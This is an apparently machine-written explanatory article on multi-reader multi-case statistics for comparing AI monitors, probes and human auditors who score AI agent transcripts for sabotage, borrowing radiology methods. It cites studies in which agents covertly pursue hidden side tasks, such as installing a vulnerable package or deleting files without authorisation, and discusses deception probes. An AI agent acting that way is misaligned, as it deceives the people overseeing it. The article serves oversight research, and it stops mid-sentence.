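# Comparing AI monitors with human auditors when both readers and cases vary

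## AI monitors, human auditors and the ROC curve

AI oversight means checking what AI systems do in order to catch harmful or unauthorised behaviour. Much of this work is reading transcripts of the actions of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running commands and using software tools. A person or another program reads each transcript and judges how suspicious it looks. To decide which reviewers to rely on, researchers give them the same transcripts and compare how well each one separates bad behaviour from ordinary work. Radiologists have compared doctors this way for decades, using scans instead of transcripts. Their statistical methods are called multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) analysis.

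Suppose five human auditors and one language model score the same 100 agent transcripts, 50 bad and 50 benign. On AUC, a common measure that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, the auditors average 0.80 and the model gets 0.84. How much we can learn from this gap of 0.04 depends on how much it would have changed if the researchers had picked other transcripts, hired other auditors, or run the model again.

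### Language models, probes and people

In MRMC terms, a *reader* is any person or system that scores cases, and a *case* is one item to be scored, such as a whole transcript, a single step of a transcript, a code change or a conversation. A *monitor* is an automated reader.

One common type of monitor is a language model with a prompt. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), from METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, describes a typical set-up. METR gave agents a main task and a hidden side task, such as installing a software package with a known security hole. The monitor's prompt contained the main task, an instruction to look for unrelated activity, and the transcript, but not the side task. The monitor returned its estimated probability that the agent was pursuing something other than its assignment. The prompt's contents make a large difference to detection.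 With GPT-5 as the agent, monitors caught on average 52% of successful side tasks when the transcript showed only the agent's visible actions, and 80% when it also included the agent's reasoning.

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations rather than on text. Activations are the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes its input. For *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026), researchers ran code samples through five language models, recorded the activations at a chosen layer, condensed them (for instance by averaging) and fitted a probe to predict which samples were insecure. On 152 held-out samples, the probes were right 72 to 77% of the time. The same models, asked for a plain yes or no, were right 49 to 52% of the time, which is near chance. Some of that gap exists because the probes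 had trained on samples from the same collection.

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a human annotator checked 30 transcripts against a written rubric, without knowing which model had produced them or what an automated judge had concluded. The annotator marked whether the behaviour was present and whether the case was a tough call, could answer "can't tell", and gave a reason. This output is coarser than a probability, but some language-model monitors give output that is just as coarse. In *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, one version of GPT-5.2 reads another model's written reasoning and returns only a class label.

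Monitors and human readers sometimes return no score, and researchers must then decide how to treat the missing value. METR entered a probability of 0 when a transcript was too long for the monitor, which happened on 23% of runs for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), a comparison of probes and prompted monitors, one monitor refused to score 3,434 of 21,720 agent steps, and one version of the results counts a refusal as the highest possible suspicion. The agreement statistics exclude the annotator's "can't tell" cases. Mallett, Halligan and colleagues (2014), in *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, describe colon scans for which radiologists gave no confidence score unless they saw a polyp. The analysts filled in zeros, and zero became the most common score for every radiologist they examined. A missing score can therefore rank as a reader's lowest or highest,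 depending on a convention unrelated to the reader's skill.

### From scores to a curve

To check the scores, researchers need a *reference label* for each case, bad or benign. In its monitoring study, METR can label the cases from the set-up because it knows which agents had a side task. Other collections label behaviour that had already occurred or that researchers had prompted. For example, METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) has 10,919 labelled transcripts from 21 models.

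To turn scores into decisions, somebody must pick a *threshold* and flag every case that scores at or above it. A reader's *true positive rate* is the share of bad cases it flags, and its *false positive rate* is the share of benign cases it flags. METR, for example, set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 5% of benign runs.

Take a reader who scores six transcripts from 0 to 10. The three bad ones get 9, 7 and 4; the three benign ones get 8, 3 and 2. Lowering the threshold step by step gives:

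| Flag scores of | Bad cases flagged | Benign cases flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or more | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 8 or more | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 7 or more | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 4 or more | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 3 or more | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 or more | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 | 1 |

The *ROC curve* (short for "receiver operating characteristic") plots the last two columns against each other, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis. The *AUC* is the area under the curve. Here the curve has height 1/3 over the first third of the horizontal axis and height 1 over the rest, so the area is 1/9 + 2/3 = 7/9, or about 0.78.

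There is a quicker way to the same number. Pair every bad case with every benign one and count how often the bad case has the higher score:

AUC = (wins + ½ × ties) / (number of bad cases × number of benign cases)

The 9 is higher than all three benign scores. The 7 and the 4 are each lower than the 8 but higher than the other two, so 7 of the 9 pairs are ranked correctly. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this equivalence to radiologists by showing that the area is the chance that a random diseased case looks more suspicious to the reader than a random healthy one. In their worked example, a single reader rated 109 brain scans on a five-point scale and ranked 2,642 of 2,958 pairs correctly, counting ties as half, for an AUC of 0.893. The opening example has 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs. The average auditor ranks the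 equivalent of 2,000 of them correctly, and the language model 2,100.

AUC depends only on the order of scores, so an auditor who scores every case two points higher than a colleague has the same AUC. This is convenient with human readers, since Mallett and colleagues found that doctors used the confidence scale in different ways despite common instructions. The opening example averages five separate AUCs because pooling the auditors' raw scores would compare one person's 6 with another's, and the two may not mean the same thing. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) makes a similar distinction for conversations. An AUC calculated within each conversation and then averaged describes a monitor that may use a different threshold each time. A deployed monitor uses one threshold for every conversation, and the AUC pooled across conversations measures that. Either AUC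 describes ranking and "leaves open where a monitor would cut", which is a real weakness when a team can tolerate very few false alarms.

Giving only yes-or-no answers can lower a reader's AUC. If the reader in the table had reported only "flag" for scores of 7 or more, most of the ordering would have been lost to ties and the AUC would be 0.67 instead of 0.78, even though the reader's opinion of the transcripts would be the same. AUC therefore isn't a fair way to compare an auditor's verdicts with a model's probabilities unless the auditor also uses a graded scale.

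### Three ways to get a different gap

Start with the transcripts. If the benign case that scored 8 had been a less odd-looking one that scored 5, the reader would have won 8 of 9 pairs and the AUC would be 0.89. One case out of six can do that; one out of 100 can't, but the effect does not go away. Hanley and McNeil give a formula for the standard error of an AUC *A* that comes from sampling *m* bad and *n* benign cases:

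SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn)

Q₁ is the chance that two random bad cases both outscore one random benign case, and Q₂ is the chance that one random bad case outscores two random benign ones. If A is the AUC, Q₁ is approximately A/(2 − A) and Q₂ is approximately 2A²/(1 + A). With 50 bad cases, 50 benign cases and an AUC of 0.80, the standard error is about 0.045, so the 95% interval for a single reader runs from roughly 0.71 to 0.89.

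The gap between two individual readers varies less than that might suggest, because they score the same cases and a hard batch tends to lower both readers' performance. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the gap is again about 0.045, which is still larger than the gap of 0.04.

So far, the new transcripts have come from the same source as the old ones. Changing the source can affect the comparison between monitors more. *Telling FIBS* compares a probe with a "self-monitor", which is the agent's own model prompted to act as a monitor. The probe's AUC was higher by 0.023, 0.106 and 0.013 for three different agents. Each figure is based on more than 31,000 agent steps, so chance variation among individual steps is unlikely to explain how much they differ. Changing the agent changed both the cases and the models reading them.

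The choice of auditors matters too, and radiology has a close parallel to the opening example. Smith and Hillis (2025), in *MRMCaov for R User Guide*, reanalyse a study in which five radiologists looked for tears in the wall of the aorta, using two kinds of MRI scan of the same 114 patients. The average AUC was 0.911 with the first kind and 0.952 with the second, a gap of 0.041. One radiologist had a gap of 0.112 and another had almost none, and leaving out the first would cut the average gap to 0.023. When Smith and Hillis account for uncertainty from both radiologists and patients, the 95% interval runs from 0.014 in favour of the first kind of scan to 0.095 in favour of the second (p = 0.13), so five radiologists and 114 patients were too few to settle a difference of this size.

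Auditors of AI transcripts seem to disagree much more on some tasks than on others. The usual measure of agreement is kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of people who labelled chatbot replies against a rubric reached a kappa of 0.76, and people and a language-model judge reached 0.71. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), nine people judged from text alone whether agents had followed instructions about how to do their work, and their kappa was 0.13. Fifteen of the sessions were compliant, and the majority of raters identified none of them. Some of this surely reflects missing information rather than quirks of those nine people. Six language models did only modestly better than chance on the same items, while an automatic check of the agents' tool logs was right at least 95% of the time. When the text lacks the evidence auditors need, the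 differences between them are mostly differences in guessing.

Setting a language model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero does not quite guarantee that a second run will give the same verdicts, though researchers often assume it does. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four language-model judges ten times each on identical inputs at temperature zero. Between 0.13% and about 10% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports rates of 2.8% and 7.9% for two other models. All of these are older models, and they were judging the quality of answers, not spotting sabotage.

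The flips affect an AUC only if they reorder the cases. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports that as temperature rose from 0 to 1, the typical spread of a judge's repeated scores for the same item grew from 0.07 to 1.01, but the correlation between its ranking and the true order stayed near 0.88. This is somewhat reassuring, but the ranking used the mean of five runs, and averaging hides much of the variation that a single run would show. Ayyagari likewise found that, for the main judge, most of the noise cancelled out in the overall rankings, and that the limited sample of prompts added more uncertainty to them than the judge's inconsistency did.

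Rewording a judge's prompt can change its results more than running the same prompt again. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), changing the temperature moved one judge's results by at most 0.6 percentage points, while changing the structure of the prompt moved results by more than 5 points for one pairing of judge and agent model. A model with a new prompt is in effect a new reader. A trained probe, by contrast, always gives the same score for the same activations. Its scores also depend on its training sample, but that variation would appear only if the probe were retrained on a different sample.

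### What the usual error bar covers

Metz et al. combine these pieces in one model for radiology, which splits the variation in readers' judgements into differences among cases, among readers, and between repeated readings by the same person. Error bars in oversight research often cover only the variation among cases. A standard way to compute them is the bootstrap. From a set of 100 transcripts, researchers draw 100 at random, allowing repeats, and recompute the gap. They do this a few thousand times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

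The five auditors and the single run of the language model stay the same in every draw, so the resulting interval shows how the gap would vary if the same people and run were tested on new transcripts from the same source. That may be most of what a company with exactly five auditors wants to know. But a paper that concludes that language models beat human auditors makes a claim about auditors in general (in statistical terms, it treats them as a random factor, not a fixed one), and the bootstrap over transcripts doesn't measure how the gap would vary with different auditors.

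More transcripts would not fix this. With 100,000 of them, the error bar would shrink almost to zero, but the study would still have only five auditors. If auditors' skill in the wider population varies with a standard deviation of, say, 0.05 in AUC, the average of five has a standard error of 0.05/√5, or about 0.022, however many transcripts they read. About half of the 0.04 gap could therefore come from which auditors happened to sign up.

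Resampling can also miss some of the variation among cases. METR's bootstrap resamples agent runs, and METR says in a footnote that it does not directly account for the choice of the nine side tasks. The error bars therefore mostly reflect how much results would vary across more runs of the same side tasks.

### Where MRMC analysis comes from

Radiologists came to the problem early because they had several doctors reading the same images and wanted conclusions about doctors and patients outside the study. Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz proposed a method for this in 1992, and Obuchowski and Rockette followed in 1995 with an analysis of variance of the readers' AUCs. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) credits Hillis and colleagues with later unifying and improving the two methods. The methods are now routine in studies for the US Food and Drug Administration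 (FDA), in which doctors typically read the same scans with and without detection software. The FDA's non-binding guidance for makers of such software, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), recommends the MRMC approach and asks for confidence intervals that account for variability among readers and among cases, and for uncertainty in the reference labels where that applies. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (2023), by Petrick, Chen and colleagues at the FDA, adds a requirement that statistical analysis cannot satisfy: the readers and the patients in the study both have to be representative of the people the conclusion is about.

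## Which readers and cases a result speaks for

Whether auditors are a fixed or a random factor depends on what the researchers want to claim. Suppose five auditors score a set of transcripts alone and, some weeks later, score them again with a monitor's help. An auditor's *true gap* is the average improvement in AUC that the auditor would show over very many fresh sets of transcripts. The auditors, or readers, are a *fixed factor* if the researchers want to estimate the average true gap of those five people, and a *random factor* if they want to estimate the average in the population the five came from. The transcripts, or cases, are likewise fixed if the conclusion concerns only the transcripts in the study, and random if it concerns all the transcripts that the same source might produce.

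Whether readers are treated as fixed or random can change the conclusion. Suppose the five readers' true gaps are 0.10, 0.05, 0.04, 0.01 and 0, and the researchers have enough transcripts to know these numbers almost exactly. With readers fixed, almost no uncertainty remains, and the monitor helps these five people by 0.04 on average. With readers random, the five gaps are a small sample. Their standard deviation of 0.039 gives the average a standard error of about 0.018, and the 95% interval runs from −0.01 to 0.09, so the monitor might not help auditors in general.

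### Three inference situations

Hillis and Schartz distinguish three analyses, according to which factors are random:

| Readers | Cases | What a significant difference licenses |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | The conditions differ on average for readers like those in the study, judging cases like those in the study. |
| Fixed | Random | The conditions differ on average for these particular readers, judging new cases of the same kind. |
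| Random | Fixed | The conditions differ on average for readers like those in the study, judging these particular cases. |

Even when readers are fixed, a result that holds on average may not hold for every reader. In the example above, the group of five benefited on average, but one member gained nothing.

Researchers usually want to treat both readers and cases as random. Fixing the cases is less common, and Hillis and Schartz suggest it mainly for comparing kinds of reader, such as radiologists and residents, when a study lacks the power to generalise to both readers and cases. An AI company could fix the cases to test whether security engineers do better than general contractors on a set of past incidents. When every reader works under both conditions, the analysis with fixed cases is a paired t-test on the readers' AUCs.

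The calculation for random readers is possible with two or three readers, but Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four, and preferably more, before generalising to readers and cases together. With fewer, they advise treating readers as fixed, because four or five people are more likely to represent a population than two. Having more readers also narrows the 95% interval in the paired t-test, which extends 12.7 standard errors either side of the average with two readers, 3.2 with four and 2.8 with five. Four is still a rule of thumb, and four auditors who all trained at the same firm would meet it without representing auditors elsewhere. Hillis and Schartz also ask authors to state which population their conclusions apply to, and complain that many don't.

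### What counts as a reader

To decide what counts as one reader, researchers can ask what they would need a new sample of to repeat the study with new readers. For human auditors, that is usually the person. But if two auditors discuss each transcript and agree on a score, the pair is the reader, and a study with five such pairs has five readers, not ten. Its conclusion applies to pairs, who may do better or worse than the same people working alone.

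With a language model, the reader could be the model, the prompt or the sampling run. The run is the easiest to rule out, because sending the same prompt to the same model again is like asking a radiologist to reread an image on another day, which the MRMC model counts as variation within a reader.

Whether each model or each prompt counts as a reader depends on the claim. If a company has committed to one model and wants to know whether its monitoring would work as well with other reasonable wordings of the prompt, each prompt is a reader. A claim about language models in general requires testing several models, and each model is a reader.

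Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, treats prompts, models and runs as separate sources of variation. In a simulation, three models graded 120 pieces of learners' English, using four wordings of one rubric and five runs of each. Repeated runs of a single prompt on a single model agreed very closely, with a typical reliability of 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When Kishore also counted prompts and models as sources of error, the reliability of a single score fell to 0.74. Kishore chose the variances, so these numbers illustrate the problem but don't measure its size in practice. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found the problem in real data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. The usual 95% intervals don't account for the choice of judge model and prompt wording.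 They contained the right value less often as the number of items grew, because extra items narrow the interval around a value that is specific to one judge and one prompt.

If prompts are the readers, researchers have to decide which prompts belong to the population. Kishore counts a rewording that adds a criterion as a different instrument, and says that nearly identical rewordings hide how much prompts matter. The tutorial recommends settling the rubric first, varying only features that shouldn't affect the grade, such as the order of the descriptions, and having two experts confirm that the versions are equivalent.

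For a probe, the variation comes from training. Chen and Gallas (2010) compared the choice of training set, for automated classifiers in general, to the choice of readers, and the choice of test set to the choice of cases. On this view, a trained probe is one reader from the population of probes that the same recipe would produce with other training samples and random seeds.

Avanaki, Espig and colleagues (2013) ran a study this way in *Integration of spatio-temporal contrast sensitivity with a multi-slice channelized Hotelling observer*, which simulated how people find lesions in three-dimensional breast scans. Their readers were five copies of one algorithm. They divided 6,000 scans into six non-overlapping parts, trained each copy on a different part, and tested all five on the sixth. They then ran an MRMC analysis on the scores, as they might have done with five radiologists, to get an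 average AUC and its variance.

Separate training sets make the copies properly independent, but each copy learns from only a fraction of the scans. The result therefore describes the algorithm at that training size, and a copy trained on all the scans would probably do better. Avanaki and colleagues also suggest adjusting the number of copies to minimise the variance of the AUC. That step shouldn't be used to compare monitors, because choosing the number that happens to give the smallest error bar tends to make the error bar too small.

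Probe studies more often vary the seed alone. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports 95% error bars from training each probe three times with different seeds. These error bars cover only retrainings of the same probe on the same data. Even so, the seed can matter. *A small HER2 reader for routine H&E slides* (2026) tests classifiers that predict a breast cancer marker from tissue slides. The AUCs of single seeds averaged 0.797 with a standard deviation of 0.023, so a gap of 0.02 or 0.03 between two copies that differ only in their seed would be unremarkable.

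Even retraining a probe on new data may not reveal most of the variation in its performance. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) analyzes deception probes trained on a model's activations under a pair of instructions, one to be honest and one to deceive. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUC, while the choice of training dataset explained 2.5%. A researcher who retrained such a probe on ten datasets with the same instruction pair would see similar results and could easily mistake that for robustness.

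### Repeated runs, many prompts, related models and ensembles

Ten runs of one prompt are repeated readings by one reader. Entering them as ten readers produces an interval that describes only future runs of that prompt. Averaging them removes some noise but improves reliability only slightly. In Kishore's simulation, going from one run to five raised reliability from 0.74 to 0.78, while four calls spread over two prompts and two models reached 0.88.

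Ten prompts for one model can count as ten readers if the conclusion is limited to that model. How much they differ may depend on the measure. In *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (2026), the AI safety organisation Apollo Research removed one component at a time from a 281-line monitoring prompt and had three models score 1,094 coding-agent transcripts for severity. Seven of the eight removals left the ranking of transcripts unchanged within the noise. The exception was removing the instruction to reason in writing before scoring. Removing the scoring rubric hardly affected the ranking but moved the scores further from the reference severities. Prompts could therefore be almost interchangeable as readers in a study of AUC but quite different in a study with a fixed threshold. By Kishore's standard, though, a prompt without its rubric is a different instrument, not another draw from the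 same population.

Five models from two companies are harder to classify, because models from one company may resemble each other. The most relevant evidence comes from Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026). Apollo planted failures such as exposed passwords and unauthorised deletions in real coding sessions, and 16 models scored 2,904 of the resulting transcripts for severity from 1 to 10. Apollo subtracted each model's score from a reference score and checked whether pairs of models erred in the same direction on the same transcripts. The correlation of these errors reached 0.78 between Claude models and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Google's Gemini models showed no comparable correlation with each other.

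Other studies differ on how much a model's company matters. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which labelled products for online shops, judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a smaller difference on a task about whether one sentence follows from another (about 0.44 within families and 0.39 across), and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models pick the better of two answers. Among the strongest models, those from different companies shared errors about as much as Gemini models did with each other. These studies used different tasks and measures of error, so their results don't necessarily conflict, but they make it unsafe to assume that a reader from a new company will be independent.

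Kohli and Hossain and colleagues both convert the correlations into an effective number of judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli's nine models from seven families had a ρ of 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. Human annotators on the same items were worth about twice as many, according to an estimate that treats the annotators as interchangeable. The formula applies to the average of the judges' error rates and doesn't carry over directly to AUC, but it gives a rough idea of how little extra models may add.

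Ignoring the overlap between votes on the same case can change a study's conclusions. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 answer pairs, with votes from ten judges on each pair. A test that treated all 1,000 votes as independent found a significant difference in 79% of the sets, while a test that counted each pair once found one in 52%.

MRMC analysis avoids that mistake. Its variance formulas account for the errors readers share because they all read the same cases. But the standard model assumes that every pair of readers shares errors to the same degree, and that readers' skills are independent draws from the population. Three Claude models and two GPT models could easily violate both assumptions. If the real variation is between companies, the study effectively has two readers, which is below the minimum of four, and it is safer to treat the five models as fixed.

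An ensemble that averages several models' scores counts as one reader, because it returns one score per case. The tissue-slide study combines 40 trained classifiers this way and reports a single AUC of 0.809 for the ensemble. A study of one ensemble doesn't show how others would do. To generalise to other ensembles, researchers would have to build several with different members.

Apollo Research found that averaging scores from different models consistently worked better than averaging repeated runs of one model. Repeated runs cancel a model's noise but leave its bias, while two models' biases can partly offset each other. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.8, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference scores. Adding GPT-5.5 raised this to 0.91, and adding Gemini 3.1 Pro as well raised it to 0.92. Every winning combination included models from more than one company.

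Those gains are small and probably overstated, because Apollo picked the best combinations on the same transcripts it used to measure them. The reference scores also came from a pipeline of several language models that were given the failure Apollo had planted. Apollo adjusted the pipeline until it matched staff judgement in 99 of 100 hand-checked cases. A monitor could still score well by sharing the pipeline's biases, and averages of several models seem especially likely to share them.

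### Available models are not a random sample

Treating models as a random factor assumes there is a population to draw from. A few companies make most of the capable models, researchers test the ones they can get, and new models often inherit data and methods from older ones. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) puts the objection bluntly: "Models are not random population draws."

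Radiologists in reader studies aren't a random sample either, since they are the ones who agreed to take part. But the population of radiologists already exists and changes slowly, so a researcher can compare the sample with it on experience or speciality. A researcher has much less to compare a sample of "capable language models" with, because next year's models may not exist yet.

The simplest approach is to treat each named monitor as fixed. Mandujano Reyes (2026) does this in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* for six small models that answered the same 1,497 exam questions, treating only the questions as random. Kohli likewise states that the intervals hold for "these specific judges" and leave out the uncertainty from choosing them. This is the right analysis for a company deciding which monitor to deploy. In Kishore's simulation, fixing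 the models raised the reliability of the averaged scores from 0.93 to 0.98, but the higher figure applies only to that panel of models. Results from fixed models can't show that language models in general outperform auditors. The model behind a product name can also change, since providers update models without notice, so Kishore advises recording version identifiers and access dates.

Researchers who want a random factor can define a population they can sample. They can write fifty acceptable prompts and draw ten at random, or retrain a probe on ten separate samples of data. This is the strongest case for an analysis with random readers, because the draw really is random. However, the population may be too narrow. Fifty prompts by one team reflect that team's habits, and training runs that all use one instruction pair would miss the effect of changing the pair, which mattered most in the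 deception probes. The conclusion also applies only to the underlying model. Probes can't avoid this limit, because a probe reads the activations of one model and a new model needs a new probe.

Another option is to report every monitor separately. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation* gives 120 results, pooled and by model, with intervals widened to allow for the number of comparisons. One contrast was −2.7 percentage points for one model and +2.0 for another, with both intervals including zero. A single average would have hidden that spread. However, making many comparisons without such an adjustment produces false findings. When Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models and tested every pair, at least one difference looked significant in 19% of simulations, instead of the intended 5%. Separate results also leave the paper's readers to judge for themselves how far the findings generalise,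 which is hardly safer than a doubtful random-factor analysis.

None of this covers future models. Apollo Research found that newer and larger models were better monitors on average. But it recommended Gemini 3 Flash as a cheap monitor and advised against the later Gemini 3.5 Flash, which often scored whether the agent had finished its task instead of looking for violations. Researchers would not have foreseen this from a random-models analysis, because its interval describes models like those in the sample. They can keep the transcripts and human scores, keep both out of public training data, and test each new model on them when it is released.

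## Estimating reader and case variance together

When five auditors score the same 100 transcripts, the 500 ratings are not independent, because a bad transcript that looks like routine work will probably fool several auditors. If all five auditors always gave the same score, the 500 ratings would contain no more information than 100.

For one auditor with an AUC of 0.80 on 50 bad and 50 benign transcripts, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of about 0.045. If five auditors rate the same 100 transcripts and each of the 500 ratings is treated as coming from its own transcript, the formula gives 0.020. But the chance errors in the auditors' AUCs may be correlated. If the correlation between any two auditors is 0.43, roughly the value for the five radiologists in the MRI study of aortic tears, the variance of the average AUC is (1 + 4 × 0.43)/5, or 0.54, times the variance of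 a single AUC, compared with 0.2 times if the errors were independent. The standard error is then about 0.033, and the 500 ratings give about as much precision as 184 independent ones. This calculation still leaves out the variation among auditors.

Researchers sometimes pooled ratings because their software required it. *Evaluation of VGC Analyzer by Comparison with Gold Standard ROC Software* reanalyses two radiology studies that had used ROCFIT, a program for single readers, so the data from all observers had to be pooled.

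Statisticians usually handle overlapping groups with a mixed model, which gives every observation a reader effect and a case effect. Hillis, who developed much of the current MRMC method, points out that a conventional mixed model can't be used here, because a reader's AUC has no value for an individual case. Each transcript has a score, but an AUC can only be calculated from a set of bad and benign transcripts. Yes-or-no verdicts don't have this problem, since each one is right or wrong by itself. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (2026) used mixed models for the true positive rate and the Obuchowski-Rockette model for AUC.

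### The Obuchowski-Rockette model

The Obuchowski-Rockette model describes the readers' AUCs, not their ratings. Five auditors who work alone and then with a monitor's help produce ten AUCs, and the model writes each one as a sum:

AUCᵢⱼ = μ + τᵢ + Rⱼ + (τR)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

The subscript i stands for the condition and j for the reader.

- μ is the overall average AUC.
- τᵢ is the effect of condition i on readers in general. The difference between τ₂ and τ₁ is the quantity the researchers want to estimate.
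- Rⱼ is how far reader j's general skill lies above or below the average.
- (τR)ᵢⱼ is the part of the condition's effect that is peculiar to reader j. An auditor who gains more than most from the monitor has a positive value in the assisted condition.
- εᵢⱼ is the error, meaning the difference between the AUC that reader j got on these cases and the average that the same reader would get over many sets of cases.

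When readers are random, the model treats Rⱼ and (τR)ᵢⱼ as draws from normal distributions. Hillis and Schartz show that the variance of (τR)ᵢⱼ is half the variance of the readers' true gaps. If the variance of (τR)ᵢⱼ is 0.0002, the true gaps of the middle 95% of readers span about 0.08, so some readers might gain 0.08 from a monitor that doesn't help others.

The error comes both from which cases the researchers happened to draw and from the reader's inconsistency, since a reader might score the same case differently on another day. A study with one reading per case can't separate these two sources. A second reading costs far less from a language model than from a person, so oversight researchers could measure a monitor's inconsistency directly.

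Because every observed AUC contains this error, auditors' observed AUCs vary more than their skill does. Hillis, Al Mohammad and Brennan (2019), in *Estimating latent reader-performance variability using the Obuchowski-Rockette method*, studied 29 radiologists in Jordan who each read 60 chest scans. The middle 95% of the observed AUCs spanned 0.18, but after removing the error, they estimated that true ability spanned 0.07.

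In an ordinary analysis of variance, the errors are independent. Here they are correlated, because all the readers judge the same cases. The model describes the errors with one variance and three covariances. A covariance measures how far two quantities move together, and dividing it by the error variance turns it into a correlation. The last column gives the values from the aortic study:

| Quantity | AUCs involved | What it measures | Correlation |
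|---|---|---|---|
| Error variance | One reader, one condition | How much this AUC would vary over new sets of cases | 1 |
| Cov1 | Same reader, different conditions | Whether cases that lower a reader's AUC in one condition also lower it in the other | 0.43 |
| Cov2 | Same condition, different readers | Whether cases that lower one reader's AUC also lower a colleague's | 0.43 |
| Cov3 | Different readers, different conditions | Whether cases that lower one reader's AUC in one condition also lower a colleague's in the other | 0.30 |

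The guide by Smith and Hillis has a misprint in its formula, which labels Cov2 "same test, same reader". The next paragraph of the guide correctly describes two different readers.

Two AUCs that share a reader or a condition should be at least as strongly related as two that share only the cases. The model therefore assumes that Cov1 and Cov2 are each at least as large as Cov3, and that Cov3 is not negative. Obuchowski and Rockette originally suggested that Cov1 should also be at least as large as Cov2, but Hillis later showed that this constraint is unnecessary.

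### Estimating the covariances from one set of cases

The covariances describe how the readers' AUCs would vary together over many sets of cases, but researchers have only one set. They usually estimate the covariances with the jackknife, leaving out each case in turn and recomputing every AUC from the remaining cases. If two readers' AUCs tend to rise and fall together as different cases are left out, their errors are correlated.

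The reader from the earlier six-transcript example, who had an AUC of 0.78, can serve again, with a second reader who scored the same transcripts and had an AUC of 0.67:

| Case | First reader's score | Second reader's score | First reader's AUC without the case | Second reader's AUC without the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9 | 8 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Bad | 7 | 3 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Bad | 4 | 6 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
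| Benign | 8 | 7 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Benign | 3 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Benign | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Both readers found the first benign case suspicious, and both AUCs rise without it. Both fall without the first bad case, which was easy for both. The jackknife turns this pattern into a covariance:

covariance = (K − 1)/K × sum over cases of (d₁ × d₂)

K is the number of cases, and d₁ and d₂ are each reader's AUC without the case minus the average of that reader's column. The formula uses the sum of the products, not their average, because leaving out one case changes an AUC much less than drawing a whole new set would. In this example the covariance is 0.069. Replacing the product with d₁² or d₂² gives variances of 0.077 and 0.093, so the correlation is 0.82. Six cases are far too few for reliable estimates, but the steps are the same in a full study.

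Five readers and two conditions give ten AUCs, which form 45 pairs. Five pairs share a reader, 20 share a condition and 20 share neither. The analyst averages the covariances within each group to get Cov1, Cov2 and Cov3, and averages the ten variances to get the error variance.

Efron and Stein (1981), in *The Jackknife Estimate of Variance*, showed that the jackknife tends to overestimate variance. The bias is small with a moderate number of cases. In the aortic study, which had 114 cases, the jackknife estimate of the error variance is less than 2% above an unbiased estimate. The unbiased method and the DeLong method both work only for an AUC computed by counting pairs, and the DeLong method also requires every reader to judge every case under every condition. The jackknife works for any measure, but it assumes that cases are independent, so it would understate the uncertainty if many transcripts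 came from the same few tasks.

### The test and its denominator

To test whether two conditions differ, the analyst compares the observed gap with the amount of variation that could have produced it by chance:

F = MS(T) / [MS(T×R) + r × max(Cov2 − Cov3, 0)]

T stands for "test", the radiologists' word for a condition, and r is the number of readers. MS means "mean square", a measure of spread. With two conditions, MS(T) is r/2 times the square of the average gap, and MS(T×R) is half the variance of the readers' individual gaps. A large F is evidence that the conditions differ.

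MS(T×R) helps avoid mistaking a benefit to a few readers for a general one. If one auditor gains 0.15 from a monitor and four gain almost nothing, the average gap is positive, but the gaps vary so much that MS(T×R) is large and F is small. The variation also reflects inconsistency and chance effects of which cases were sampled, where these affect one reader's gap and not another's.

But MS(T×R) doesn't include luck that affects all the readers' gaps equally. Suppose the sampled transcripts happen to contain the kind of sabotage that the monitor explains best. All five auditors then improve more than they would on typical transcripts, and their gaps rise together without spreading apart. Cov2 measures the luck that readers share within a condition, and Cov3 measures the part of it that also occurs in the other condition and so cancels out of the gap. The second term of the denominator adds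 back the difference between Cov2 and Cov3, which is the shared luck that remains in the gap.

The roles of readers and cases are easier to see in the estimated variance of the average gap:

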